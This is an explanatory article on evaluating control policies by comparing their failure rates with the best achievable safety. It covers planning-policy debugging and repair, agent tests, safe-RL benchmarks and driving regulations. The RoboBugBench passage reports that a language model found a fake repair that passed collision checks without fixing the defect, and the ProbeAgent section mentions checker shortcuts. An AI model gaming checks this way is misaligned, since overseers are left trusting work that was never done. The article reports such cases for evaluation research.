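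The researchers tested the whole procedure on 13 domains, including sliding puzzles and aircraft logistics as well as the truck-line, block-stacking and control problems mentioned earlier. The analysis found at least one fault in 86% of failing runs, and in almost all of those it found exactly one.

A single fault per run partly follows from the definition. Without random outcomes, a system can leave the kernel only once, so a failing run that starts inside it must contain exactly one fault. With random outcomes, a policy can commit a fault, survive it by luck and commit another, but this seems to have been rare.

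The other 14% of failures were not necessarily unavoidable. Some of those runs may have started outside the kernel, and in others the search may have run out of time or memory. Jain and colleagues do not separate the two cases or report what share of the states on failing runs were outside the kernel. Even a run that starts outside the kernel may contain poor decisions, which measuring incurred risk can reveal if the model has probabilities.

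#### How many decisions would have to change

A bug is easier to fix if changing one decision is enough. Jain and colleagues therefore also search among policies that differ from the tested one in at most r decisions on any run. If one of these policies guarantees safety from a state, the state is r-safe.

To check this, the program gives each action a cost c(s,a), which is 0 if the tested policy would choose that action and 1 otherwise. It then repeatedly applies

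J(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s,a) + max over outcomes s′ of J(s′) ],

starting from 0, with goal states fixed at 0 and failure states at r + 1. A state is r-safe if its final value is at most r. For example, if a policy's only mistake is to accelerate at one particular point, J is 1 there. If the policy always accelerates, a safe controller has to overrule it at every step, even after the car has stopped, so no finite r is enough.

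The restriction did not help to confirm bugs, even though it left fewer policies to consider. With r = 1, the search missed a considerable share of the bugs. An unrestricted search often succeeds quickly by finding a safe loop, but a loop that contains even one changed decision repeats that change forever and so exceeds any finite limit.

The restriction made it faster to rule out safe alternatives, which sometimes sped up the search for faults. But a fault found this way may not be a true fault. If one change can no longer save the system but three could, the restricted search attributes the failure to the earlier decision too soon. The result is more useful as a measure of how hard a bug is to fix.

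### Repairing the faults and verifying the result

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, extend the procedure to repair the faults it finds. They first trained a set of 20 decision trees to imitate each neural network policy. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy picks the action with the highest total. Trees are convenient to repair because each state uses only one leaf of each tree, so changing a few scores is usually enough to change the decision in that state, whereas every weight in a neural network might affect the decision.

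The repair works in a loop:

1. Search for failing runs from a fixed set of up to 10,000 starting states and find the faults on them.
2. Change the scores as little as possible so that the policy no longer makes any of the faulty decisions found so far. If the trees cannot tell some of the states apart, add another tree.
3. Repeat until the search finds no new faults.
4. Run a verifier, which tries to prove that no failing run exists. If it finds one, look for faults on that run and continue.

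The second step only requires a different action, which may also be a fault, in which case a later round has to find and repair it. If the model is finite and a safe policy exists from every starting state, the loop will eventually produce a safe policy, given unlimited time and memory.

The table shows some of the results. An "unsafe start" is a starting state from which the policy could fail, however unlikely the failure.

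| Problem | Unsafe starts, before | Unsafe starts, after | Goal reached, before | Goal reached, after | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft logistics, 5 jigs | 100% | 0% | 69.4% | 100% | Proved safe |
| One-way truck line, 30 × 20 version | 100% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% | Out of time |
| Two-way icy truck line, 15 × 10 version | 100% | 0% | 17.2% | 13.8% | Proved safe |
| Following a car | 22.4% | 0% | 77.6% | 100% | Out of memory |
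| Stacking blocks, CI version | 1.1% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% | Proved safe |
| Stacking blocks, CA version | 1.3% | 0% | 91.8% | 37.3% | Out of time |

The verifier proved the repaired policy safe in 9 of 47 problems. In most of the others, the verifier or an earlier step ran out of time or memory. The repair also improved the policy in states where the search had found no fault. For the one-way truck line, a patch that changed only the exact states with recorded faults left 95.3% of starts unsafe, compared with 1.2% after the normal repair. But a broad repair isn't always better. The CI version of the block-stacking problem had only one recorded fault, and patching that state removed all the unsafe starts while the policy still reached the goal in 92.8% of runs.

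Cascioli and colleagues conclude that repair generally did not make policies worse at reaching the goal, except in the block-stacking problems, where the repaired policies started looping, like the robot that keeps walking between two rooms with exits. The conclusion is less impressive than it sounds, because in six problems the policy reached the goal in 0.0% of runs both before and after repair.

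Repairing every fault isn't always right. Cascioli and colleagues point out that someone crossing a road could be hit by a meteorite, so crossing may be a fault under the worst-case definition. They suggest that later work could define a fault as a decision after which no policy can keep the failure probability within a limit B. The meteorite risk would then not make crossing a fault, but small risks could accumulate over many decisions, as they could under any fixed limit on single decisions.

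### Tests for language-model agents

An agent that uses a language model to edit files or handle customer requests usually has no model of its environment that a program could search, so the evaluator needs another way to show that the task was possible. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this by requiring a working solution to every test.

Their program adapts existing benchmark tasks into new tests, each with an environment, instructions, an automatic checker and a reference solution. It accepts a test only if the reference solution passes, taking no action fails, and a separate review by a language model finds no serious defect. Over 1,451 test-building rounds, the first two checks rejected 349 candidates and the review rejected another 638. The most common problem, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would pass the checker without completing the intended work.

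The reference solution serves as the better policy, showing that failure was avoidable from the start. Huang and colleagues also looked at nine tests that every agent had failed, and the reference solution passed them all. But the program that writes the solution has seen the checker, so the comparison may hold the agent to a full-information standard. In 220 rounds, the reviewer found that the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task. An agent with only the instructions would have to guess that rule, even though a reference solution can follow it.

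After these checks, the researchers inspected 20 environments by hand and found that six still had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous format requirement. A failure in such a test may be caused by the defect, even though a passing solution exists.

To explain a failure, a language model identifies the action or omission it considers the mistake. The program then builds new tasks that recreate the suspected cause in a different setting. Of 119 explanations tested this way, 48 did not recur in any new task, while 20 had three or more new tasks and recurred in at least two thirds of them. The rest recurred less often or had too few new tasks to judge.

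A recurring mistake is probably a habit of the agent, but it may not have caused the original failure. Huang and colleagues do not check whether the agent could still have succeeded just before and just after the suspected mistake. An evaluator could test this by saving the environment at both points and letting a stronger agent continue from each. If the stronger agent often succeeds from the first point but never from the second, the mistake probably caused the failure. If it succeeds from both, the original agent could still have recovered.

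### What a clean test does not prove

A test that finds no faults may have missed some. Even after 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A targeted search can find rarer failures, but when it finds none, it gives no comparable limit on the failure rate.

A search can miss many failures. In their repair experiments, Cascioli and colleagues also ran their loop without the verifier, using only the search to find failures. On two versions of the icy two-way truck line, this left 29% and 46% of the tested starts unsafe. With the verifier, both figures fell to zero, and the verifier proved both policies safe. The search alone did just as well on nearly all the other problems, but an evaluator could not have known that in advance.

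A policy can also fail without committing a fault. No policy can guarantee safety on the icy one-way line, where the verifier found a failing run with no faults. Every start had remained unsafe after the faults were repaired.

Even a proof of safety covers only the failures that the evaluator defined. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated repair of robot software, initially had 15 tests, ten of which checked only that the robot did not collide with anything. Its developers wrote a fake repair that left the original defect in place, and the repair passed even though the robot moved only about 10^−18 metres. A language model found the same trick without prompting in all five of its attempts.

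The measuring equipment can fail too. For about a day, the same benchmark recorded zero for every telemetry reading while the robots moved normally. Two checks missed the problem because neither used those readings. An evaluator can guard against this by planting a known fault in a copy of the policy and running the whole procedure on it. If the procedure doesn't find the planted fault, a clean result for the real policy is very weak evidence that it has no faults.

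## Where relative scores and failure rates disagree

Suppose a company tests two delivery policies, P and Q, at different sites. The safest policy fails with probability 0.30 from hard starting states and never fails from easy ones.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability from hard starts (V_min = 0.30) | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Failure probability from easy starts (V_min = 0) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
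| Share of hard starts in its test | 80% | 20% |
| Failure rate | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Average safety gap | 2.4 points | 11.0 points |

Q has the lower overall failure rate, but P's rate is closer to the best achievable from the states it was tested on. P is the better policy because it fails less often than Q from both hard and easy starts. Its overall failure rate is higher only because a larger share of its test starts were hard.

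If the company tests both policies on an even mix of hard and easy starts, P fails in 18% of runs and Q in 27.5%, with average gaps of 3 and 12.5 points. P is better by 9.5 points on both measures because V_min is the same for both policies and cancels out. This holds for any shared set of starts, so an evaluator who only wants to rank policies can test them on the same starts and ignore V_min. If testing is already finished, the evaluator can instead reweight the failure rates to a common mix, provided the records show which starts were hard.

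Subtracting V_min is a weaker remedy. It removes the unavoidable failures, but the avoidable ones may also depend on how hard the start is. Suppose P's gap from hard starts were 0.12, still better than Q's 0.15. If the company tested P only from hard starts and Q only from easy ones, the average gaps would be 0.12 for P and 0.10 for Q, and Q would look better.

Relative scores that involve division can disagree with the failure rate even when policies are compared from the same starts. Suppose the safest policy never fails from either of two starts, while the most dangerous policy fails with probability 0.01 from the first and 1 from the second. The normalised gap at each start is then a policy's failure probability divided by the most dangerous policy's. A policy that fails with probabilities 0.01 and 0.10 has gaps of 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55. A policy that fails with probabilities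 0 and 0.40 has an average gap of only 0.20, although it fails nearly four times as often overall.

### When the policy creates its own hard situations

The same table can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose P and Q drive cars, and each start is the moment a car reaches a crossing. A crossing is hard if the car arrives fast. P usually arrives fast, so 80% of its crossings are hard, while Q slows down, so only 20% of its crossings are. P's failure rate of 26.4% now reflects its own driving, and Q is safer. P still does better on the average gap because the comparison begins after P has chosen its speed.

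We can correct this by starting the comparison before the approach. If the safest approach makes 20% of crossings hard, V_min at that earlier point is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The safety gap is then 0.204 for P and 0.11 for Q. Incurred risk adds up to the gap, so we can also see where each policy adds risk. P incurs 0.18 by approaching too fast and 0.024 at the crossing, while Q incurs all of its 0.11 at the crossing. A policy that approached like Q and crossed like P would fail 9.6% of the time.

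### What safe-learning benchmarks measure

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually compare algorithms on the same tasks, so differences in starting states rarely distort their rankings. Their benchmarks use absolute criteria. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji, Zhang and colleagues simulate robots that run, push boxes or navigate to goals. A robot incurs a cost when it touches a pillar, enters a hazard zone, displaces a fragile vase or moves too fast. The researchers total the cost of each run, average the totals and divide by a limit of 25, so a result of 1 or less is within the limit. They use the same limit for every task, although the scale of the costs depends on the task, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes.

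*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster successor, keeps the cost limit of 25 and has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a six-legged robot must walk with two, three or four feet off the ground, depending on the level. The algorithm CRPO stayed within the limit on six of the eight tasks at the easiest level, five at the middle level and three at the hardest. This might mean that CRPO performs poorly on harder tasks, or that the lowest achievable cost on some of those tasks is above the limit.

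The other results rule out the second explanation. The PPOLag algorithm met the limit on every task at the two harder levels, and the PPOPID algorithm met it on every task at the easiest level. The limit was therefore achievable on every task, and CRPO's breaches were avoidable. But PPOLag earned low rewards, so its results don't prove that a higher-reward policy could also have met the limit. Meeting the limit of 25 also doesn't show how low the cost could have gone, because a policy with an average cost of 20 passes even if another could have achieved 0.

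An average can also hide rare disasters. Nine runs with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 200 have an average cost of 20, which passes. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) objects that such averages spread the danger of one moment over a whole run, although a collision takes only a single step. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions, instead reports the depth of the worst violation. This distinguishes minor violations from severe ones, but it is still an absolute measure that doesn't account for whether the violation was avoidable.

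A benchmark can determine how policies are judged even when a method trains them with a different criterion. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains policies with information about whether safety is still achievable from each state. It judges them by average cost per run, over 20 runs for each of three trained policies, to allow comparison with earlier methods.

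Papers also define terms differently. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) defines the violation rate as the number of violations divided by the length of the run, while *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as the probability that a run contains a violation. A policy that commits ten violations in every 1,000-step run has a rate of 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second. "Regret" normally means the gap between a policy's performance and the best achievable, but the "cost regret" in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) is the total of all violations during training, avoidable or not.

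#### Starts from which no policy is safe

When scoring a policy, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX include avoidable and unavoidable costs in the same average. Work on training separates the two more often. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, distinguishes infeasible states from policies that are infeasible in a particular state.

Some researchers address the problem in the training setup, by excluding starting states where a violation is unavoidable or by exempting them from the safety constraint. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) redraws the starting state until a safety filter can certify that a safe course exists from it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) assumes in its theory that the agent doesn't start where a violation is unavoidable. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) allows such starts but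 applies its safety constraint only to the others, because continuing to optimise for states that can't be made safe damages performance.

An evaluator who filtered the starts in the delivery example would keep only the easy ones. P would fail in 4% of runs and Q in 10%, and each failure rate would equal the policy's gap. But the test would no longer show that Q also does badly from hard starts, where its gap is 0.15.

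Starts from which failure is unavoidable may be rare in these benchmarks. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) located the infeasible states in a custom environment and found very little overlap with starts drawn in three ways, so safe control existed from almost every start. In such an environment, the failure rate and the average gap at the start are nearly equal. But one simulated environment is weak evidence about hospitals or roads, where people and machines often start in danger.

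### Studies that compute both measures

*Analyzing neural network behavior*, by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2023), is one of the few studies that publish both a learned policy's failure probability and the best achievable one for the same states. It uses Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. The controller can change the car's speed by one unit in each direction per move, but on the slippery track some of these changes fail.

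The researchers trained neural networks with a 20% chance that each change of speed would fail, then raised it to 50% as a stress test. They estimated how often the network reached the goal when starting at rest in each cell of the map, and a model checker computed the highest achievable probability of doing so. Some failures were unavoidable because even the best policy could not always reach the goal. But the network matched the best policy only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere.

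The comparison shows that the network, as well as the ice, was at fault over much of the map, which an analyst looking only at the failure rate might have missed. The size of the network's share is hard to judge because the study presents the results as coloured maps and does not report an average gap between the network's safety and the best achievable.

In other studies, the two measures can match or differ substantially. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports that a trained policy for the road-crossing game Freeway reached its goal with probability 0.7, when 1.0 was possible. If missing the goal counts as failure, the failure probability and the gap are both 0.3. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) calculated a best achievable reward of 0.827 in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice with holes in it. With the usual reward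 of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, even the best possible policy fails about 17% of the time, and a policy that fails 20% of the time has a gap of less than 3 percentage points.

The share of states in which a policy agrees with an expert can't replace either the gap or the failure rate. As the *Frozen Lake* study points out, a policy can match the expert in every state but one and still do badly if its choice in that state leads into a hole.

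Published results often omit the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve, which an evaluator needs. In a third game from the model-checking study, the trained policy collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84. The study reports 1.0 for the model without the policy, but this appears to be the highest possible collision probability rather than the lowest. Without the minimum, we can't tell whether the policy performed poorly or collisions were nearly unavoidable. A second query to the same model checker would provide it.

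### Choosing training tasks by failure or by regret

Research on automatically generated training tasks offers more direct evidence that the choice of measure matters. In this research, an adversary designs tasks for a learning agent and gets a reward that depends on how the agent does. If the adversary is rewarded when the agent fails, it can succeed by making the task impossible, for example by walling off the goal of a maze, and the agent then learns nothing.

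In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) added a second agent and rewarded the maze-building adversary with the second agent's score minus the first's, as an estimate of regret. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero, and gets the most for mazes that only the second agent can solve. Agents trained this way coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail.

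Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to choosing which states to practise from in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*. Their method periodically tests the agent from stored states, then trains it more from those with high estimated regret. To see what regret adds, they also ran a version that favours states where the agent performs poorly, whether or not it could do better there.

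A Racetrack map built for this comparison has a narrow alley in which even the best policy has a reduced chance of success. The version without regret kept returning to the alley after further practice had stopped helping. The version with regret practised there long enough to learn it, then practised elsewhere. In a test of a second variant of the method, using regret raised both the average reward and the probability of reaching the goal. These results are good evidence that failure-based training can waste practice on states where the policy can't improve further, but they don't show how common the problem is, because the map was designed to show it.

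The regret estimate is also too rough to measure avoidable failure. It compares the agent's current result with the best earlier result from any nearby state, but two nearby positions on opposite sides of a wall can have very different chances of success. If the method has never tested a nearby state, it uses perfect performance as the comparison, so it counts failure from an impossible state as entirely avoidable.

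Regret has another problem when the agent lacks information. An adversary rewarded for regret against a fully informed controller could keep producing tasks like the earlier one, with a hazard behind one of two doors, even though practice can't help the agent on them.

An evaluator who generates tests automatically must also choose whether to search for failures or for regret. Searching for failures may fill the test set with cases that no policy could survive, while searching for regret favours cases that a better policy would survive.

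### How many runs each measure needs

Failure rates are expensive to compare when failures are rare. To distinguish failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each policy. For 1.0% and 1.2%, this is about 43,000. Power is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Subtracting V_min from each failure rate does not reduce the number of runs needed to compare two policies. If the policies fail in 1.0% and 1.2% of runs, and 0.9 percentage points of each rate are unavoidable, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3 points. The second gap is three times the first, but the difference is still 0.2 points and the outcome of each run varies just as much, so the evaluator still needs 43,000 runs per policy.

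The calculation also assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. Bongers explains in *ERCIM News* that guarantees based on a fixed sample generally no longer hold when analysts can start and stop collecting data as they like. An evaluator who checks after every thousand runs and stops at the first significant result will report false differences more than 5% of the time. Methods designed for continuous monitoring avoid this problem.

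Comparing training algorithms takes repeated training as well as repeated testing, because the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one run and a bad one in the next. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their algorithms 20 times per task. The 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two training runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was. With five or fewer runs, a 20% difference between two algorithms could easily be noise, however many times the evaluator tests each policy.

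Comparing a policy with the optimum in every state takes even more computation. The Racetrack researchers ran simulations from each cell of maps of increasing size, and their scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time. Policies that nearly always succeeded or nearly always crashed needed few runs per cell, while those in between needed more because their outcomes varied most.

#### Subtracting luck

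A value function can greatly reduce the number of runs needed by removing luck from each result. Researchers developed this approach for poker, where a good player can lose many hands to bad cards. AIVAT, an estimator by Burch and colleagues, subtracts the estimated value of lucky deals from a player's winnings and also removes luck in the player's own randomised choices. In no-limit poker, it can reduce the number of hands needed more than tenfold.

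The same method works for failures. Let U(s) be any estimate of the probability of failure from state s, set to 1 after a failure and 0 after a safe finish. After each action, the evaluator calculates the average of U over the possible next states and subtracts it from the U of the state that occurred. This difference is the luck in that step. The evaluator then subtracts the total luck over all steps from the run's outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) to get the corrected result.

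The luck averages zero at every step, even if U is wrong, so the corrected results have the right average. For the robot that crosses three patches of ice with a 0.1 chance of falling on each, the evaluator might guess a U of 0.5 whenever the robot is about to cross a patch. After the first crossing, the average U is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The luck is therefore 0.45 if the robot falls and −0.05 if it gets across.

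| What happens | Probability | Ordinary result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on the first patch | 0.100 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Falls on the second patch | 0.090 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Falls on the third patch | 0.081 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Crosses all three | 0.729 | 0 | 0.20 |

Both columns of results average 0.271, the true failure probability, but the corrected results vary much less. Even with a poor guess for U, the evaluator needs only about a ninth as many runs for the same precision. A similar reduction would bring 43,000 runs down to about 4,700. A better guess would help more, and the ideal U, the tested policy's own failure probability from each state, would remove all the variation.

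The correction protects the failure rate from errors in U, but not the safety gap, because the evaluator still has to subtract the true V_min at the start. The correction also requires the probabilities of the chance events. A poker analyst can calculate these from the deck, and an evaluator with a simulator can estimate them by sampling the next step many times. On a real road, nobody knows the exact chance that a pedestrian will step out, and a wrong probability can bias the result.

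### The case for each measure

There is a strong case for using the failure rate to decide whether to deploy a policy, because the public bears every failure, including the unavoidable ones. From a hard start, P fails 32% of the time and the safest policy would fail 30% of the time, but somebody chose to send the robot there. If the job could have been left undone without harming anyone, V_min before the choice to send the robot is 0, and the gap equals the failure rate. A company deciding where to operate should therefore not excuse failures just because they were unavoidable once the robot arrived.

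Measuring the failure rate also doesn't require a model of what a better policy could have done. A developer can make the gap look smaller by assuming conditions that raise V_min, such as unusually reckless pedestrians. A crash count is harder to manipulate, although the developer can still lower it by choosing easy routes.

That weakness is also an argument for the relative measure. An operator of rescue robots who is judged by failure rate has a reason to refuse the hardest calls, even if refusing would leave the people waiting worse off. Judging the operator by the gap from the best achievable safety removes much of the penalty for accepting those calls.

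The relative measure is also more useful for assigning blame and deciding what to fix. P fails 264 times in 1,000 delivery runs, but only about 24 of those failures are excess. An engineer who tried to fix all 264 by changing the policy would mostly be working on failures that no policy could prevent.

A small gap can't justify releasing a policy whose failure rate is unacceptable, but a large gap still matters when the failure rate is acceptable. If the company used Q only from easy starts, its 10% failure rate would look much better than P's 26.4%. Yet all of Q's failures would be avoidable, and switching to P would prevent more than half of them.

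## Preventable collisions: the relative standard in automated driving

Regulators have written a relative standard for automated driving into law. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits automated lane keeping systems from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". These systems take over steering and speed at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

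de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose a way to put numbers on both conditions. The regulation itself has numbers only for "preventable". A situation is preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided the collision, so the reference controller is a model of a person instead of the safest possible policy. An annex offers two such models as guidance for three situations: a car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away to reveal an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

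### A car cuts in

The simpler model has fixed delays and can only brake. When another car cuts in, the model driver goes through three steps:

1. **Perception.** Cars normally wander a little within their lane. The driver starts to assess the risk once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and takes 0.4 seconds to do so.
2. **Reaction delay.** Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow.
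3. **Braking.** If a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current speeds, the driver brakes, reaching 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) after 0.6 seconds.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and catching up with a car in the next lane that is travelling at 10 m/s. The slower car starts moving sideways into the automated car's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Each car is initially 0.8 m from the line between the lanes. The table shows what the model driver does from the moment the other car leaves its normal range, for two starting distances.

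| Stage | Time at end of stage | Distance left, starting from 12 m | Distance left, starting from 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.40 s | 9.6 m | 7.6 m |
| Reaction delay | 1.15 s | 5.1 m | 3.1 m |
| Brakes build up | 1.75 s | 2.0 m | Collision at 1.74 s |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 2.24 s | 1.0 m | |

From 12 m, the model driver avoids the collision, so it is preventable, and an automated car that crashed from that distance would fail the standard. From 10 m, the model driver hits the other car at a relative speed of 3.8 m/s, so the collision is unpreventable. The boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions is 11.0 m.

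Under the other model in the annex, the Fuzzy Safety Model, the same collision at 10 m is preventable. Its 0.75-second reaction time starts as soon as the other car moves sideways on a course that could lead to a collision. The model then brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² normally and 6 m/s² in an emergency. In this example it brakes about 0.8 seconds earlier than the fixed-delay model, so even gentle braking leaves more than 2 m to spare.

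A formula in the main text of the regulation also applies. The system must avoid a car that cuts in at a steady, lower speed if the time to collision exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the line, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. Here v_rel is the difference in speed, 6 m/s, so the threshold is 0.85 seconds. In the 10 m case, the tyre reaches that point with 5.65 m left, or 0.94 seconds. The system therefore has to avoid the collision. A manufacturer who relied on the fixed-delay model alone would excuse a crash that the main text forbids.

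### What a human standard excuses

A machine can react much faster than either model. Suppose an automated car has the same brakes as the fixed-delay model but starts braking 0.2 seconds after the other car leaves its normal range, instead of 1.15 seconds. It then needs a starting distance of only 5.3 m to avoid a collision. At starting distances between 5.3 m and 11 m, the machine can avoid a collision that the model driver can't. If the machine crashes from 8 m because of a poor decision, its safety gap is 0 compared with the model driver and 1 compared with the best it could have done.

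The regulation's annex notes that automated systems may be able to prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards. The main text requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and doesn't mention human drivers in that sentence. Read literally, this requirement sets a best-achievable standard, although the annex's models only separate the collisions a human driver could prevent from those a human driver could not.

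A practical argument for the human boundary is that it holds every manufacturer to the same model driver. The best achievable safety depends on a car's own sensors and brakes, so a test based on it would be stricter for a manufacturer that fitted better sensors than for one that fitted worse ones. But the human standard does not rise as machines improve, so over time it will excuse more collisions that a good machine could have prevented.

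### Do the model drivers behave like real ones?

A human standard also needs an accurate model of a human. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event without the volunteer's braking and let each model drive instead. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

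| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the volunteer | 27 | 10 at most |
| Typical (median) difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model crashed in 3 of the 24 events where a reaction was necessary. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. People react faster when a situation is more urgent, but this model always reacts after 1.15 seconds, regardless of the other car's speed sideways. The Fuzzy Safety Model was sometimes too cautious. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the volunteer, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away.

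Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model is neither competent nor careful and that the other model may be too careful. The evidence on timing is fairly strong, since the differences were large and in a consistent direction. The evidence on collisions is weaker, because with 3 collisions in 24 events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The sample also included only events in which the volunteer avoided a collision, so a model could match the volunteers on that measure but never beat them. Even so, a competent and careful driver should have done at least as well as these volunteers, who were not an elite group and two thirds of whom were under 35.

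If the fixed-delay model is too slow, the regulation's boundary is too lenient, and an approved car may crash where ordinary drivers do not. If the model is too fast, regulators would fail cars for collisions that no human could have prevented. This might also encourage manufacturers to build cars that brake for every small movement in the next lane, which annoys passengers and endangers the traffic behind.

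### The rules in 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in general, not only lane keeping. These rules still use a human comparison but leave the choice of driver model open. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

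The rules are not yet in force under the treaty that also covers Regulation No. 157. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

The new regulation relies less on pass-fail tests. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describe a greater role for the manufacturer's safety management, its "safety case" (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring of cars on the road. A separate guidance document, which may be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), will explain how to apply the human standard.

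The United Kingdom has influenced that guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), it proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the competent and careful standard. They could use a reference driver, as in Regulation No. 157, or a description of good driving behaviour. Another draft, also summarised there, adds that neither approach is presumed better and that a manufacturer may combine them. This flexibility avoids writing a flawed model into law, but two manufacturers could judge the same collision differently, so an approval will be hard to interpret without knowing which comparison the manufacturer used.

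British law sets a similar standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without them. The second aim matters because a fleet could drive as well as careful humans and still increase the total number of crashes by adding traffic.

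### Waymo's attentive driver and its crash record

Waymo uses its own reference driver, called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly the danger develops, whereas the regulation's model uses a fixed delay. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company compares its system with NIEON in situations where someone else creates the danger. Changing one number in the response-time formula makes NIEON respond faster or slower, much like choosing a driver from a different percentile of the population, so a result against NIEON means little unless that number is given.

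Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2022) simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing a driver who had been responding to someone else's mistake with either NIEON, the model of an attentive human, or Waymo's system. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. It therefore had a third fewer collisions than NIEON, and at least an eighth of the crashes were preventable by a machine but excusable under a human standard. The sample was small, and Waymo ran the study itself. The selection was also the reverse of that in the near-crash study, since every real driver had failed to avoid a collision, so an attentive driver was bound to look good.

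Crash rates on real roads show a much larger advantage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. These figures include crashes that other people caused.

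Insurance claims are a rough measure of responsibility, because a driver's liability insurer normally pays only if the driver was at least partly to blame. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. There were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, compared with the 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

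All three kinds of evidence favour Waymo's system over human drivers, but the size of the advantage differs between them. One reason is that the crash rates and claims cover all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, while NIEON models a driver who is none of these. A car could beat the average driver by a wide margin and an attentive one by a small margin. Another reason is that the simulations start after somebody else has created the danger, so they leave out any advantage the system gains by not creating dangers or by staying out of them.

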